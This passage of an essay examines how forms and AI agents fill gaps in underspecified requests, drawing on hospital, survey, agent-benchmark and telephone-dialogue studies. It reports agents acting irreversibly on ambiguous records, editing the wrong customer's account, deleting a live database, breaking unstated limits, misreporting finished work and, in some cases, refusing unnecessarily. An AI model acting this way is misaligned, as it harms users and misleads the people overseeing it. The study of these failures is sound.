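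The sum didn't look like a mistake to the lenders who received it, either. Some kept about $500 million, arguing that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed and that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such an error. Furman ruled in 2021 that they could keep the money. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), the appeals court overturned that ruling 3–0, noting that the debt wasn't due for another three years. The exact amount made the payment look deliberate, whereas a vague instruction would probably have led someone to ask what Citibank meant.

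People can also read too much into the values a form displays. The hospital's software listed doses in the units the pharmacy stocked. The pharmacy might stock a drug in 10 mg units even though doctors usually gave 20 or 30 mg, and some junior doctors ordered 10 mg because they thought it was the usual dose or the lowest effective one. Of the junior doctors surveyed, 73% had used the display in the previous three months to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed, and 82% to work out a range of doses. Koppel and colleagues don't report how many of these orders were wrong.

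A fixed option can even be ambiguous. When a patient left surgery late in the evening, the plan might be to start a drug "tomorrow" at seven. If the intern entered "tomorrow" after midnight, the order was still precise, but the word now referred to the following day, so the patient waited an extra day.

### Cases that don't fit the categories

In the same survey, 92% of the junior doctors said the software's inflexibility made it hard to specify some medicines or to order any that were not on the hospital's standard list. For 24%, this happened at least daily. Doctors often couldn't enter unusual details, such as the angle for a scan. A handwritten order has room for any drug and dose, but in the software, drugs outside the standard list went in a separate part of the screen, and the orders didn't always reach the pharmacy. In one case, a drug to prevent organ rejection never appeared among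 the patient's medicines, and staff overlooked it for six days.

A form can also ask for a decision that the user doesn't know enough to make. The hospital had recently begun requiring doctors to name the fluid in which to dissolve an antibiotic. A few fluids react badly with certain antibiotics, and many junior doctors didn't know which combinations to avoid. Pharmacists caught many of the resulting errors. Suhm's telephone customers had a similar problem, since they knew their internet connection had failed but not why.

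These findings come from one hospital, whose mostly monochrome software looked old even then. The survey measured how often doctors ran into risky situations, not how many patients came to harm. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. Paper orders had their own errors, such as illegible handwriting. Earlier studies had found that ordering by computer reduced medication errors by 17–81%, although most counted potential errors rather than actual harm. The findings show that structured entry causes errors of its own, but they don't justify going back to paper, and the study didn't test conversation.

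### No field for what matters

*Improving Access to Online Health Information With Conversational Agents* (Bickmore, Utami and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool for finding clinical trials. Before building it, the researchers drew on a study in which people chose between descriptions of trials and explained their choices. Some of their reasons matched fields in the US National Cancer Institute's database, such as cancer type and location. But people also cared about how painful, invasive and time-consuming the procedures were likely to be, and the database had no fields for these. A patient could therefore fill in the whole search form without mentioning the thing that would decide whether she took part.

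The researchers trained software to estimate the three missing qualities from the text of each trial's description, then used the estimates to sort the results. Another designer could add three more fields, but some users will always care about something that no field covers. Economists and lawyers have studied why.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies work on incomplete contracts to AI systems. A complete contract would specify what someone hired to do a job receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because people can't foresee every circumstance, working out and writing down more terms takes effort, and some circumstances can't be described clearly or verified afterwards. The paper's example of a contract that only looks complete is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas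 next Tuesday for $200. Like a finished order form, it gives a product, quantity, date and price. But the parties presumably don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

If 20 things might go wrong with the Boston trip, and each either happens or doesn't, there are more than a million (2²⁰) possible combinations. A form could cover each problem separately with only 20 questions, but the best response to one problem may depend on another. For example, if the airline cancels the flight, the traveller may want the next one, unless her client has also moved the meeting.

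Many of those questions wouldn't be worth asking anyway. Suppose a problem affects one traveller in 10,000 and costs her $200, and a question about it takes ten seconds to answer. Together, 10,000 travellers would spend nearly 28 hours answering it to save one of them $200. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then. An agent can similarly wait until the problem arises and contact only the traveller affected.

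Incomplete contracts work as well as they do because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. If someone is paid to carry boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't cover vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think a rule such as "avoid breaking things" would solve this, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients. They suggest that AI systems will need to learn to predict what a community would consider wrong in a particular situation.

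Forms have depended on people to notice when an entry may not match what the user intended. When an order looked questionable, the hospital's pharmacists phoned the doctor. They could catch a problem the form's designer hadn't anticipated because they understood what the order was for. An automated system that carries out a completed form without such a person lacks that protection, however precise the form is.

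The gaps in a form therefore arise when someone designs it, whereas an agent fills the gaps in a request while carrying it out. Everyone who uses a form faces the same gaps, so one poor design can mislead thousands of people, as it did in Palm Beach, but officials can also find the fault and correct it for everybody. An agent can respond to what has happened to one traveller, which no designer could have listed in advance. But it may treat the next traveller differently, and neither traveller may learn that the agent made a choice.

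### Does a conversation find out more?

Bickmore and colleagues tested their search tool in a randomised trial with 89 people, nearly all of whom had cancer. One group used the National Cancer Institute's ordinary search page, which combined keywords with menus. The other talked to an animated character that asked about their needs, explained difficult words, read text aloud and regularly let them review and change their search criteria. In the standardised task, participants had to find a treatment trial for Rosa, a 70-year-old with breast cancer.

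| Searching for Rosa | Animated character | Ordinary search page |
|---|---|---|
| Found a correct trial, all participants | 18 of 42 (43%) | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| Found a correct trial, low health literacy | 5 of 14 (36%) | 0 of 8 |
| Average time | 8.2 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Only the difference in satisfaction is clear. The paper emphasises the second row, because nobody with low health literacy (difficulty finding and using medical information) succeeded with the ordinary page. It gives a *p*-value of .05 for that comparison, but the chi-squared test it used is unreliable for groups this small, and Fisher's exact test gives about .12. About a third of American adults have low health literacy, so the need is real. The result is promising, but 22 people are too few to establish it.

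It is also weak evidence for free language, because participants never typed or spoke a request. They answered the character by choosing from a list of replies, which changed at each turn. The tool was a form presented as a conversation, with help at each step. If it did improve people's searches, the explanations and the order of the questions may have been the cause.

Survey experiments come closer to testing free text. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), about 600 people answered mostly open-ended questions, half in an ordinary online survey and half with a chatbot that asked follow-up questions when an answer needed them. Across more than 5,200 answers, those given to the chatbot were more informative, relevant, specific and clear. Both groups wrote in their own words, so the improvement came from talking to something that responded rather than from replacing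 a list of options with free text.

None of those four qualities guarantees that an answer is true. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people to different versions of a survey about subjects such as the economy, news sources and people's jobs. In one version, a chatbot could ask for more detail or for a more relevant answer. In another, it sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. Answers became more detailed and informative with the chatbot, though people felt slightly worse about the survey. But people tended to agree with the category it proposed even when it was wrong. This slightly increased the number of false classifications and left the survey with mistakes that respondents had apparently approved.

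In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of respondents said that an AI interview captured their individual views much better than a standard survey did, but many still preferred the standard survey for the next round. Those who had chosen to speak rather than type strongly preferred the AI interview, though they may have already liked talking when they made that choice.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

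Researchers can test whether extra information is accurate by using it to predict what people will choose later. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did this with 388 participants in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Some participants spent up to five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements in new cases: whether they would like to read a particular article, when stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, and which email addresses a program should accept as valid.

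The score was the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual answer. A model that gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article scored 0.8 if she did and 0.2 if she didn't. GPT-4 generated yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions, or examples to accept or reject, depending on the version of the experiment. These methods scored higher than the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also reflected how quickly the information arrived. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph for all three subjects, though for stealing bread the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Participants generally found answering questions no harder than writing, and often easier.

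Predictions based on participants' paragraphs about email addresses were slightly worse than predictions made with no information from them. This may have been chance, but some people had described rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A form with a field for permitted endings would have recorded the same rule and rejected the address. Seeing an example helped this person discover what they wanted, and an empty text box or form field would not have.

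The success of GPT-4's yes-or-no questions may not carry over to forms, because GPT-4 could choose each question based on the earlier answers, and participants could say more than yes or no. When asked whether to allow special characters in usernames, one participant replied that an underscore was fine but a plus sign was not, a distinction that a single tick-box could not have recorded.

Li and colleagues didn't compare the model's questions with a carefully designed questionnaire, so part of the benefit may come from being asked anything at all. The closest comparison was in the article task, where some participants instead rated existing articles, either chosen at random or picked to cover a range of subjects. GPT-4's questions, especially the open-ended ones, led to significantly better predictions than either set of ratings. This suggests that the choice of questions matters, at least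 for tastes as varied as what people like to read. For a booking, where the airline already knows most of the details it needs, a fixed list of questions might do just as well.

People probably also differ in how much questioning they want. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes Ditto, a system that creates interfaces for drawing out what its users want. In the first study, responses to this approach varied more between people than between tasks, and participants began to develop preferences about how Ditto should question them. The researchers then built a profile of these preferences for each of three participants who used Ditto for three days. A printed form can't adapt in this way, but a three-day trial with three people is too small to show whether such profiles lead to more accurate requests.

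## What do AI agents do with what a request leaves open?

A traveller asks an agent to book her usual hotel in Boston, but her past trips include three stays at each of two hotels there. The agent could check other sources, such as her calendar or her employer's travel policy. It could ask her which hotel she means. It could also choose one and carry on, with or without telling her what it assumed.

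An agent can check the user's records without any effort from her, but this works only if they contain the answer. If it asks her a question, it interrupts her. If it states an assumption, that helps only if she reads it in time. If it guesses wrong without telling her, she may not find out until she arrives. In tests from 2026, which of these things agents did depended on the model and on what information its tools returned.

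### When may an agent act?

In Zhao and colleagues' Sophia Silva example, the user's request to cancel a flight reservation takes for granted that only one reservation fits the name. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if each claim behind the request is settled, resolved or disclosed.

An agent's observations establish a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation that fits them. Suppose an agent needs to confirm the claim that there is exactly one reservation before cancelling it. If a search lists every match and returns one reservation, the claim is true and the agent can cancel. If the search reports two matches, the claim is false. If the search returns only the first match it finds, there could be one reservation or more, so the claim stays open.

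The agent can then ask. Let *Q* be the claims it has put to the user as open questions, *V* the claims she has decided in favour of the action (or told it to ignore), and *D* the claims it has told her about while she can still undo the action. The agent may act if and only if, for every claim φ behind the request,

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ *Q* ∩ *V*, or φ ∈ *D*.

This is stricter than Horvitz's rule, which weighs the burden of asking a question against the risk of a mistake. Here the agent has to look or ask no matter how unlikely a second reservation is. If its search tool returns only the first match, it must ask every user, including those with just one reservation. Zhao and colleagues accept this and mostly blame the tool.

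They also prove that an agent can't make up for such a tool by being more cautious. If everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one reservation or two, it takes the same steps with the same probabilities in both cases until it asks a question. An agent that cancels 95% of the time when there is one reservation will also cancel 95% of the time when there are two. A stricter instruction can lower the second rate only if it lowers the first as well.

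### One reservation or two

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the Sophia Silva one, each naming a record in a small database. The agent had tools to search, open a record and take an action it could not reverse. In October 2026, the researchers ran each agent 80 times per condition, varying what the search returned across conditions. They tested 36 earlier agents, built on models such as DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and three of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

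The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent acted. Two records match in every row except the first.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First match, no sign of another | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| First match, with a note that others may exist | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
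| First match, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A count of two disproves the claim as well as a list of two does, but the earlier agents acted far more often after a count. Most of them could report the count correctly when the researchers asked for it separately. In most of their runs, though, they didn't open the second record, and they then acted about three-quarters of the time. When they did open it, they rarely acted. The agents also differed widely from one another. DeepSeek V3.2 acted in 3% of runs after a count, while Llama 4 Maverick acted in 98% even when shown both records.

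More reasoning helped at least one model. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the counted record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% and acted in 3%, though it still acted nearly every time when there was only one record.

When the tool gave a count of matches, the three newest models opened the second record in every run and never acted. Each model had only 80 such runs, so its true rate of acting could be as high as about 4%, but the improvement is still large. It depended on the tool's hint. With no sign of a second record, these models acted about as often as they did when only one existed, as the proof predicts. A note that others might exist made them cautious even when there was only one match, so some users would get a question they didn't need.

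An extra instruction also made many earlier agents too cautious. It told them to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if a description fitted several records. After a count showed two matching records, agents acted 9% of the time with the instruction, compared with 54% without it. But only seven of the 36 agents applied the instruction selectively. Sixteen acted in at most a quarter of runs even when exactly one record matched.

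Users can also state their assumptions, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." Among earlier agents, 27 reliably carried out such requests when the claim was true. When the record showed one item in the folder, these agents still acted in 28% of runs on average, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. Telling an agent why an action is safe therefore gave it a claim to check.

But when users added "There is only one" to requests like the Sophia Silva one, 18 earlier agents acted in 78% of runs after counting two, up from 65% without that sentence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record they were going to change but trusted claims about other records. Adding a sentence to an instruction can therefore make a mistake more likely if the sentence is false. The newest models checked both kinds of claim and did not act on the false ones.

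### The wrong customer's account

These tests were short and had a single request each. Zhao and colleagues also changed tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated shopper, by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code. The shop's original search tool returns only the first matching customer. When that was the wrong person, 13 earlier agents changed that person's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been very careful after a count, did so in about 20% of conversations.

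The researchers tried three other search tools. One returned every match, and another returned every match but hid part of each street address. The third, the "street check", returned no account until the shopper gave a street that matched one. The table shows results for the 13 earlier agents when the simulated shopper knew her street. Every row except the first and last averages the results from both database orders, with the wrong customer first and with the wrong customer second.

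| Search tool | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no second customer | not possible | not possible | 66.0% |
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Hiding part of the address led agents to leak information through their questions instead. They read out both streets so the shopper could choose, and in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen, they named the other customer's street. With the street check, the agent had nothing to reveal.

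The street check amounts to a required form field that appears only when needed. It requires the one detail that distinguishes the two accounts, which a general question may not elicit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes came after the shopper gave an answer that did not contain enough to tell the two accounts apart, and none came after an answer that did.

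The zeros in the last row follow from the tool's design, so the experiment measured only whether tasks still got done. It also assumed that the shopper was truthful. Someone who knows a customer's street could pass the check, so a real shop would also need proper authentication.

Tools that return only one match may also be rare outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 search tools and found that, among the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate when they have left some out. But nearly all of those return at least ten records, so they would have listed both customers.

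### Reports that answer a different question

A retail agent needs to find one right account. Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations, and there is no single record to check a report against. Wen and colleagues used the reworded questions from their three junior researchers to find out what people leave out when they ask for one. Of the 176 questions that gained information in the final version, 45% had first omitted the scope, such as a period, place or population. Another 37% had lacked a precise technical term, and 33% had lacked a preference, such as which criteria to compare. (Some had lacked more than one.)

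The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. They scored every report against the complete question. The table shows results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, after the researchers removed whichever of the three kinds of detail each question contained. The last three columns show what the agents did with the shortened questions.

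| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, shortened question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Removing only the scope or only a technical term also lowered most scores, while removing preferences usually had less effect.

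Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent cannot follow a restriction it has never seen. Runs that ended in a question may also have scored badly because they produced no report, which would count against GPT-5.4. The shortened versions were also drastic, because the model that wrote them was told to remove all the important details. More worryingly, the share of cited sources that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. When Wen and colleagues removed the words "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about a drug for bleeding, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients coughing up blood. A reader could confirm that the references supported the text and still have a report about the wrong patients.

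In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more of their score than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. This doesn't show that stating the assumption did any harm, because agents may notice mainly the worst gaps. A stated assumption also lets the reader see what to correct, a benefit that the report's score can't measure.

### When guessing works

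Agents that operate websites and phone apps also guess, and are often right. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a November test, agents choose items on websites using first-person images as context. The researchers reviewed 64 successful runs by three agents, running on models labelled Terra, Gemini and Doubao, to see what each agent knew when it made its choice. In 55 of these runs, the request still had at least two possible readings when the agent chose. A reply from the user had settled the question in only three.

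The three agents failed in another 20 runs. Even if they guessed in all of those too, their guesses were right in 55 of 75 runs, or 73%, which is better than a coin toss between two items. The agents probably had some reason to prefer one item, or the obvious one was usually right. A 73% success rate may be good enough for putting an item in a basket but too low for anything hard to undo. A benchmark that records only the final result scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded choice.

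In other tests, agents are less likely to succeed by luck. *AmbiBench* (February 2026) tested agents that operate phones. AutoGLM, which couldn't ask the user questions, succeeded on 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and on none with ambiguous ones. Another agent, Fairy, was worse at carrying out instructions but could ask questions, and it did better than the stronger agents on ambiguous tasks.

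Vague instructions also make an agent less consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026) tested this by rewriting instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, then having agents repeat each task. More tasks became reliable than became unreliable. An agent given the same vague request twice may choose a different reasonable interpretation each time, so a user can't learn what her usual request will do the way she learns a form's defaults.

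### Limits that nobody stated

A request can describe the result perfectly and still leave out what the agent must not do to achieve it. Huang and colleagues tested incomplete requests in October 2026 with 48 tasks, removing the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on what the agent could do. They ran five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory).

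| What the request left out | Completed the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When a request left out the goal, agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. When it left out the limits, agents finished as often as usual, but every time they finished, they had broken limits nobody had told them about. The user would have received a finished task with no hint that anything was wrong.

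Agents seldom asked the user questions about incomplete requests. They did so in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. All four harnesses ran the same five models, so how often an agent asks depends partly on the software around the model. Asking was also of little use when the request left out the limits. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had been given full information, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the limits were missing.

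Forms work better when a request leaves something open, because they enforce limits that the user has never thought about. A page for changing test settings has no button for deleting the live database. An agent with access to both can do either, and the only thing keeping it to the test system may be an instruction that the user can forget to give.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses relied on. A coding agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't enforce this, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. A more precise instruction might have prevented this, but so would a password that worked only for the staging environment,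 however the instruction was worded.

Ji and colleagues built a test from 69 routine operations, such as deleting old branches of a code project, and based many of them on real incidents. For each operation, they wrote 32 versions of the request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far the consequences could spread. They gave the resulting 2,208 requests to coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with approval prompts switched off.

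Depending on the agent, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, and the introduction as a share of runs in which the agent acted.) Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the request referred to the target vaguely, for example as "the old one". They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems, although under Horvitz's rule they should ask in such cases.

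These percentages don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Only one of the 32 versions of each request was fully explicit, and developers can usually stop an agent that is heading for the wrong target.

### Which questions are worth asking?

An agent that asked about everything would be tedious, as Shneiderman complained in 1980, so some researchers train models to ask only useful questions. In April 2026, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained such a model for software repairs. They removed some information from bug reports and feature requests, then let the model question a simulated user before a separate agent wrote the code.

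Their model, Clariti, has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. During training, it earned a reward for each set of questions:

*r* = ¼ (*r*<sub>new</sub> + *r*<sub>varied</sub> + *r*<sub>answerable</sub> + *r*<sub>relevant</sub>)

The first term penalises questions already answered in the report, and the second penalises stock questions that would fit any report. The third is the share of questions the user could answer, which the researchers approximated by checking whether the complete report contained the information. The fourth gives more weight to information that tends to help the coding agent, especially error messages. A set of questions that fails on one term scores nothing on the later ones, so the model can't earn rewards by asking for information already in the report.

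| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved, out of 250 | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, a 2025 model, and the coding agent solved about as many tasks with either one's questions (three more out of 250 with Clariti's). Missing information had lowered the share of tasks the agent solved by 19.2 percentage points, and Clariti's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or three-quarters.

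Whether the user could answer the questions mattered most. When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Most people can copy an error message, but few can explain the order in which a program's internal components run. Questions the user can't answer waste her time, and in this experiment they also seem to have hindered the coding agent.

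The simulated user had the complete report and never lost patience, so real people would probably give fewer and worse answers. The agent also had to ask all its questions before it started work, but many gaps become visible only during the work.

Deciding whether to ask at all is a separate skill. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to make this decision, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly 83.95% of the time. In the remaining cases, about one in six, it either failed to ask when it should have or asked needlessly.

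### What developers correct

Logs of real work show how often gaps cause trouble when people write their own requests and can reply to the agent, whereas benchmarks use gaps that their designers created. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents, the latest from April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done, and to classify what had gone wrong. They found 16,118 episodes, some with more than one label.

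The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes. In one, it took a request for pagination to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages. In 44% of these misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer's request had left out something important. In another 10%, the agent did more than the developer had asked, for example by changing code in response to a question about it.

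The most common problem, at 38%, was an agent breaking a limit the developer had stated explicitly. Across all episodes, Tang and colleagues attributed 36% to agents failing to follow a clear instruction and 15% to unclear instructions. Expert reviewers agreed with the cause the model chose only 72% of the time, so these figures are rough. Even so, they suggest that a perfectly specified request would have prevented only a minority of the problems these developers noticed.

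An agent's assumption appears in the data only if somebody objected to it. Assumptions that developers never noticed, or corrected themselves without comment, are missing. A disobeyed instruction is easier to spot than a gap in the request that the agent filled badly, so the logs probably understate the harm from gaps.

In about 90% of episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer or lost trust. Of the 16,118 episodes, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. But developers caught most of the problems. Among problems that were solved in the log, the agent corrected itself without an objection in only 3% of cases.

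*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection of logs, with almost 18,000 sessions by September. An earlier release makes up about a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, so the two papers are not independent. Claude Code, which accounts for most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it or objected to its work after 50.2% of their prompts. Many objections were about faulty code, which clarifying questions would not have prevented.

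A study by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gives a different impression. It found that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their own figure for questions was so much lower. Part of the difference may be that their figure averages over all turns, many of them too simple to need a question. Their users may also be atypical, since they are open-source developers who chose to publish their logs.

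### Telling the user what happened

An agent that acts on an assumption can still protect the user by telling them about it while the action can still be reversed. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 earlier agents by making the action reversible and saying so in the tool's description. Several agents that had held back now went ahead, which is justified when an action can be undone. But of the 12 that acted after a count showed two matches, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

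In 23% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in developers' logs, the agent had misdescribed its own work, typically by announcing that something was finished when it wasn't. That is about 18 cases per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce and Tang's group must have used different criteria. Tang and colleagues counted any claim of success that the developer later contradicted, including honest mistakes. Over the period they studied, breakdowns became less frequent, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

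Separate software can check for an agent's unstated assumptions before it acts, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to report them. One such guard, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the tool fits the task, whether every value in the proposed action can be traced to the user's request or to something the agent has found, and whether the request has only one reasonable reading. If the agent proposed to book a traveller's hotel with breakfast, the guard would check whether "breakfast" came from the request or from something the agent had found.

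The guard was compared with a language model that judged each action without the guard's procedure, across 11 underlying models. On one benchmark, the guard reduced the share of bad actions that got through from 44.3% to 2.1%, but on another it reduced the share only from 32.4% to 18.7%. On the second benchmark, it also interrupted fewer runs that were going to succeed, 13.0% instead of 31.2%. When the guard intervenes, it can ask the user to confirm or clarify the action, and the user then has to notice what is wrong with it.

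## Do confirmation requests catch mistaken actions?

To catch a mistaken action, a confirmation request has to show the value in doubt, reach the user while she is paying attention, and be easy to refuse. Suppose an agent picks a Thursday flight for the Boston traveller, who wants to go on Friday, and a guard stops it until she confirms. She can spot the wrong day if the request reads "Buy the 10:15 to Boston on Thursday?" rather than "Book this flight?", but she may miss it if this is the thirtieth request of the afternoon. She may also accept a flight she doesn't quite want if refusing means starting again from the departure airport.

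### Direct questions and passing mentions

Designers of telephone systems had to deal with this early, because speech recognisers made so many mistakes. The two main ways of checking a value were explicit confirmation, which asks for a yes or no before going on, and implicit confirmation, which repeats the value within the next question. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, give the example of a caller who wants a train to Swalmen. The system can ask "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" or "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" The second, implicit version saves a turn if the station is right. If it is wrong, the caller has to object to the assumed station instead of answering the question.

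Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, measured how often callers object. He analysed 449 calls to his telephone system for booking conference rooms, in which volunteers followed set scenarios. Sometimes the system asked a direct question, such as whether the caller had said 10 a.m. Sometimes it put the value into its next question, as in "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" It also mentioned values in passing when it reported results, such as finding three rooms on Monday. The table covers only cases where the value was wrong.

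| How the system presented the wrong value | Cases | Caller corrected it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 279 | 250 (90%) |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 111 (48%) |
| Passing mention | 457 | 138 (30%) |

The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the system usually chose a direct question for values it was less sure of and chose at random only about a fifth of the time. But the gaps are very large, and the order makes sense, since a caller who hears three details in one sentence can easily leave a wrong one uncorrected.

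Callers left few important mistakes uncorrected. They failed to correct 118 wrong values straight after an implicit confirmation, but they corrected 49 of these later in the call. Another 55 made no difference to the task, such as when the system wrongly recorded that the caller needed a whiteboard. That left 14 mistakes that mattered, or 6% of the original 229. Bohus concluded that people correct what they need to. An agent's user can do this only if she knows which details will matter. A traveller, for example, may not realise that her fare is non-refundable until her plans change.

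The system can also miss a user's correction. When it asked a direct question about a wrong value, 72% of replies contained a "no" or something equivalent, but the recogniser picked one up in only 61%. Many of the callers who didn't say "no" repeated the right value instead. A button on a screen would avoid the recognition problem, but it would make it harder to accept only part of a proposal, as people sometimes want to do. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a caller who agrees to travel to Amsterdam but wants a different station there.

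Their study used 120 calls to two Dutch train information systems. Callers' replies averaged 3.4 words after an explicit confirmation of a wrong value and 7.1 words after an implicit one, which suggests that objecting to something the system has assumed takes more work. The analysis leaves out cases in which callers accepted a wrong value, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. Callers reacted the same way whether the system had misheard them or had wrongly assumed something itself, such as that they wanted to travel that day.

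One caller asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system replied by asking what day the caller wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller repeated the request, and the system changed the destination to Utrecht and then to Zutphen. By then it had the departure station, the day and the time right. When the caller rejected Zutphen, the system discarded everything and asked for both stations again. A form would have kept the correct answers and let the caller change one field.

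### What direct questions cost

Direct questions catch more mistakes, but most of the questions are unnecessary. The room-booking system asked 1,438 of them, and 1,159 were about values that were already right. It asked nearly six questions for every mistake that a caller corrected.

In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino compared two versions of an Italian train information service in 1993. One made callers confirm each detail with a yes or no, while the other mostly confirmed details implicitly, several at a time. They ran two trials, the first with 20 people who had never used a computerised telephone service and the second with 15 of the laboratory's own staff.

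| Callers and version | Turns | Average call | Calls that succeeded | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, explicit | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 77.6% | 6 min 46 s |
| Newcomers, implicit | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 51.0% | 6 min 32 s |
| Staff, explicit | 21 | 5 min 09 s | 96.6% | 5 min 20 s |
| Staff, implicit | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 83.3% | 3 min 35 s |

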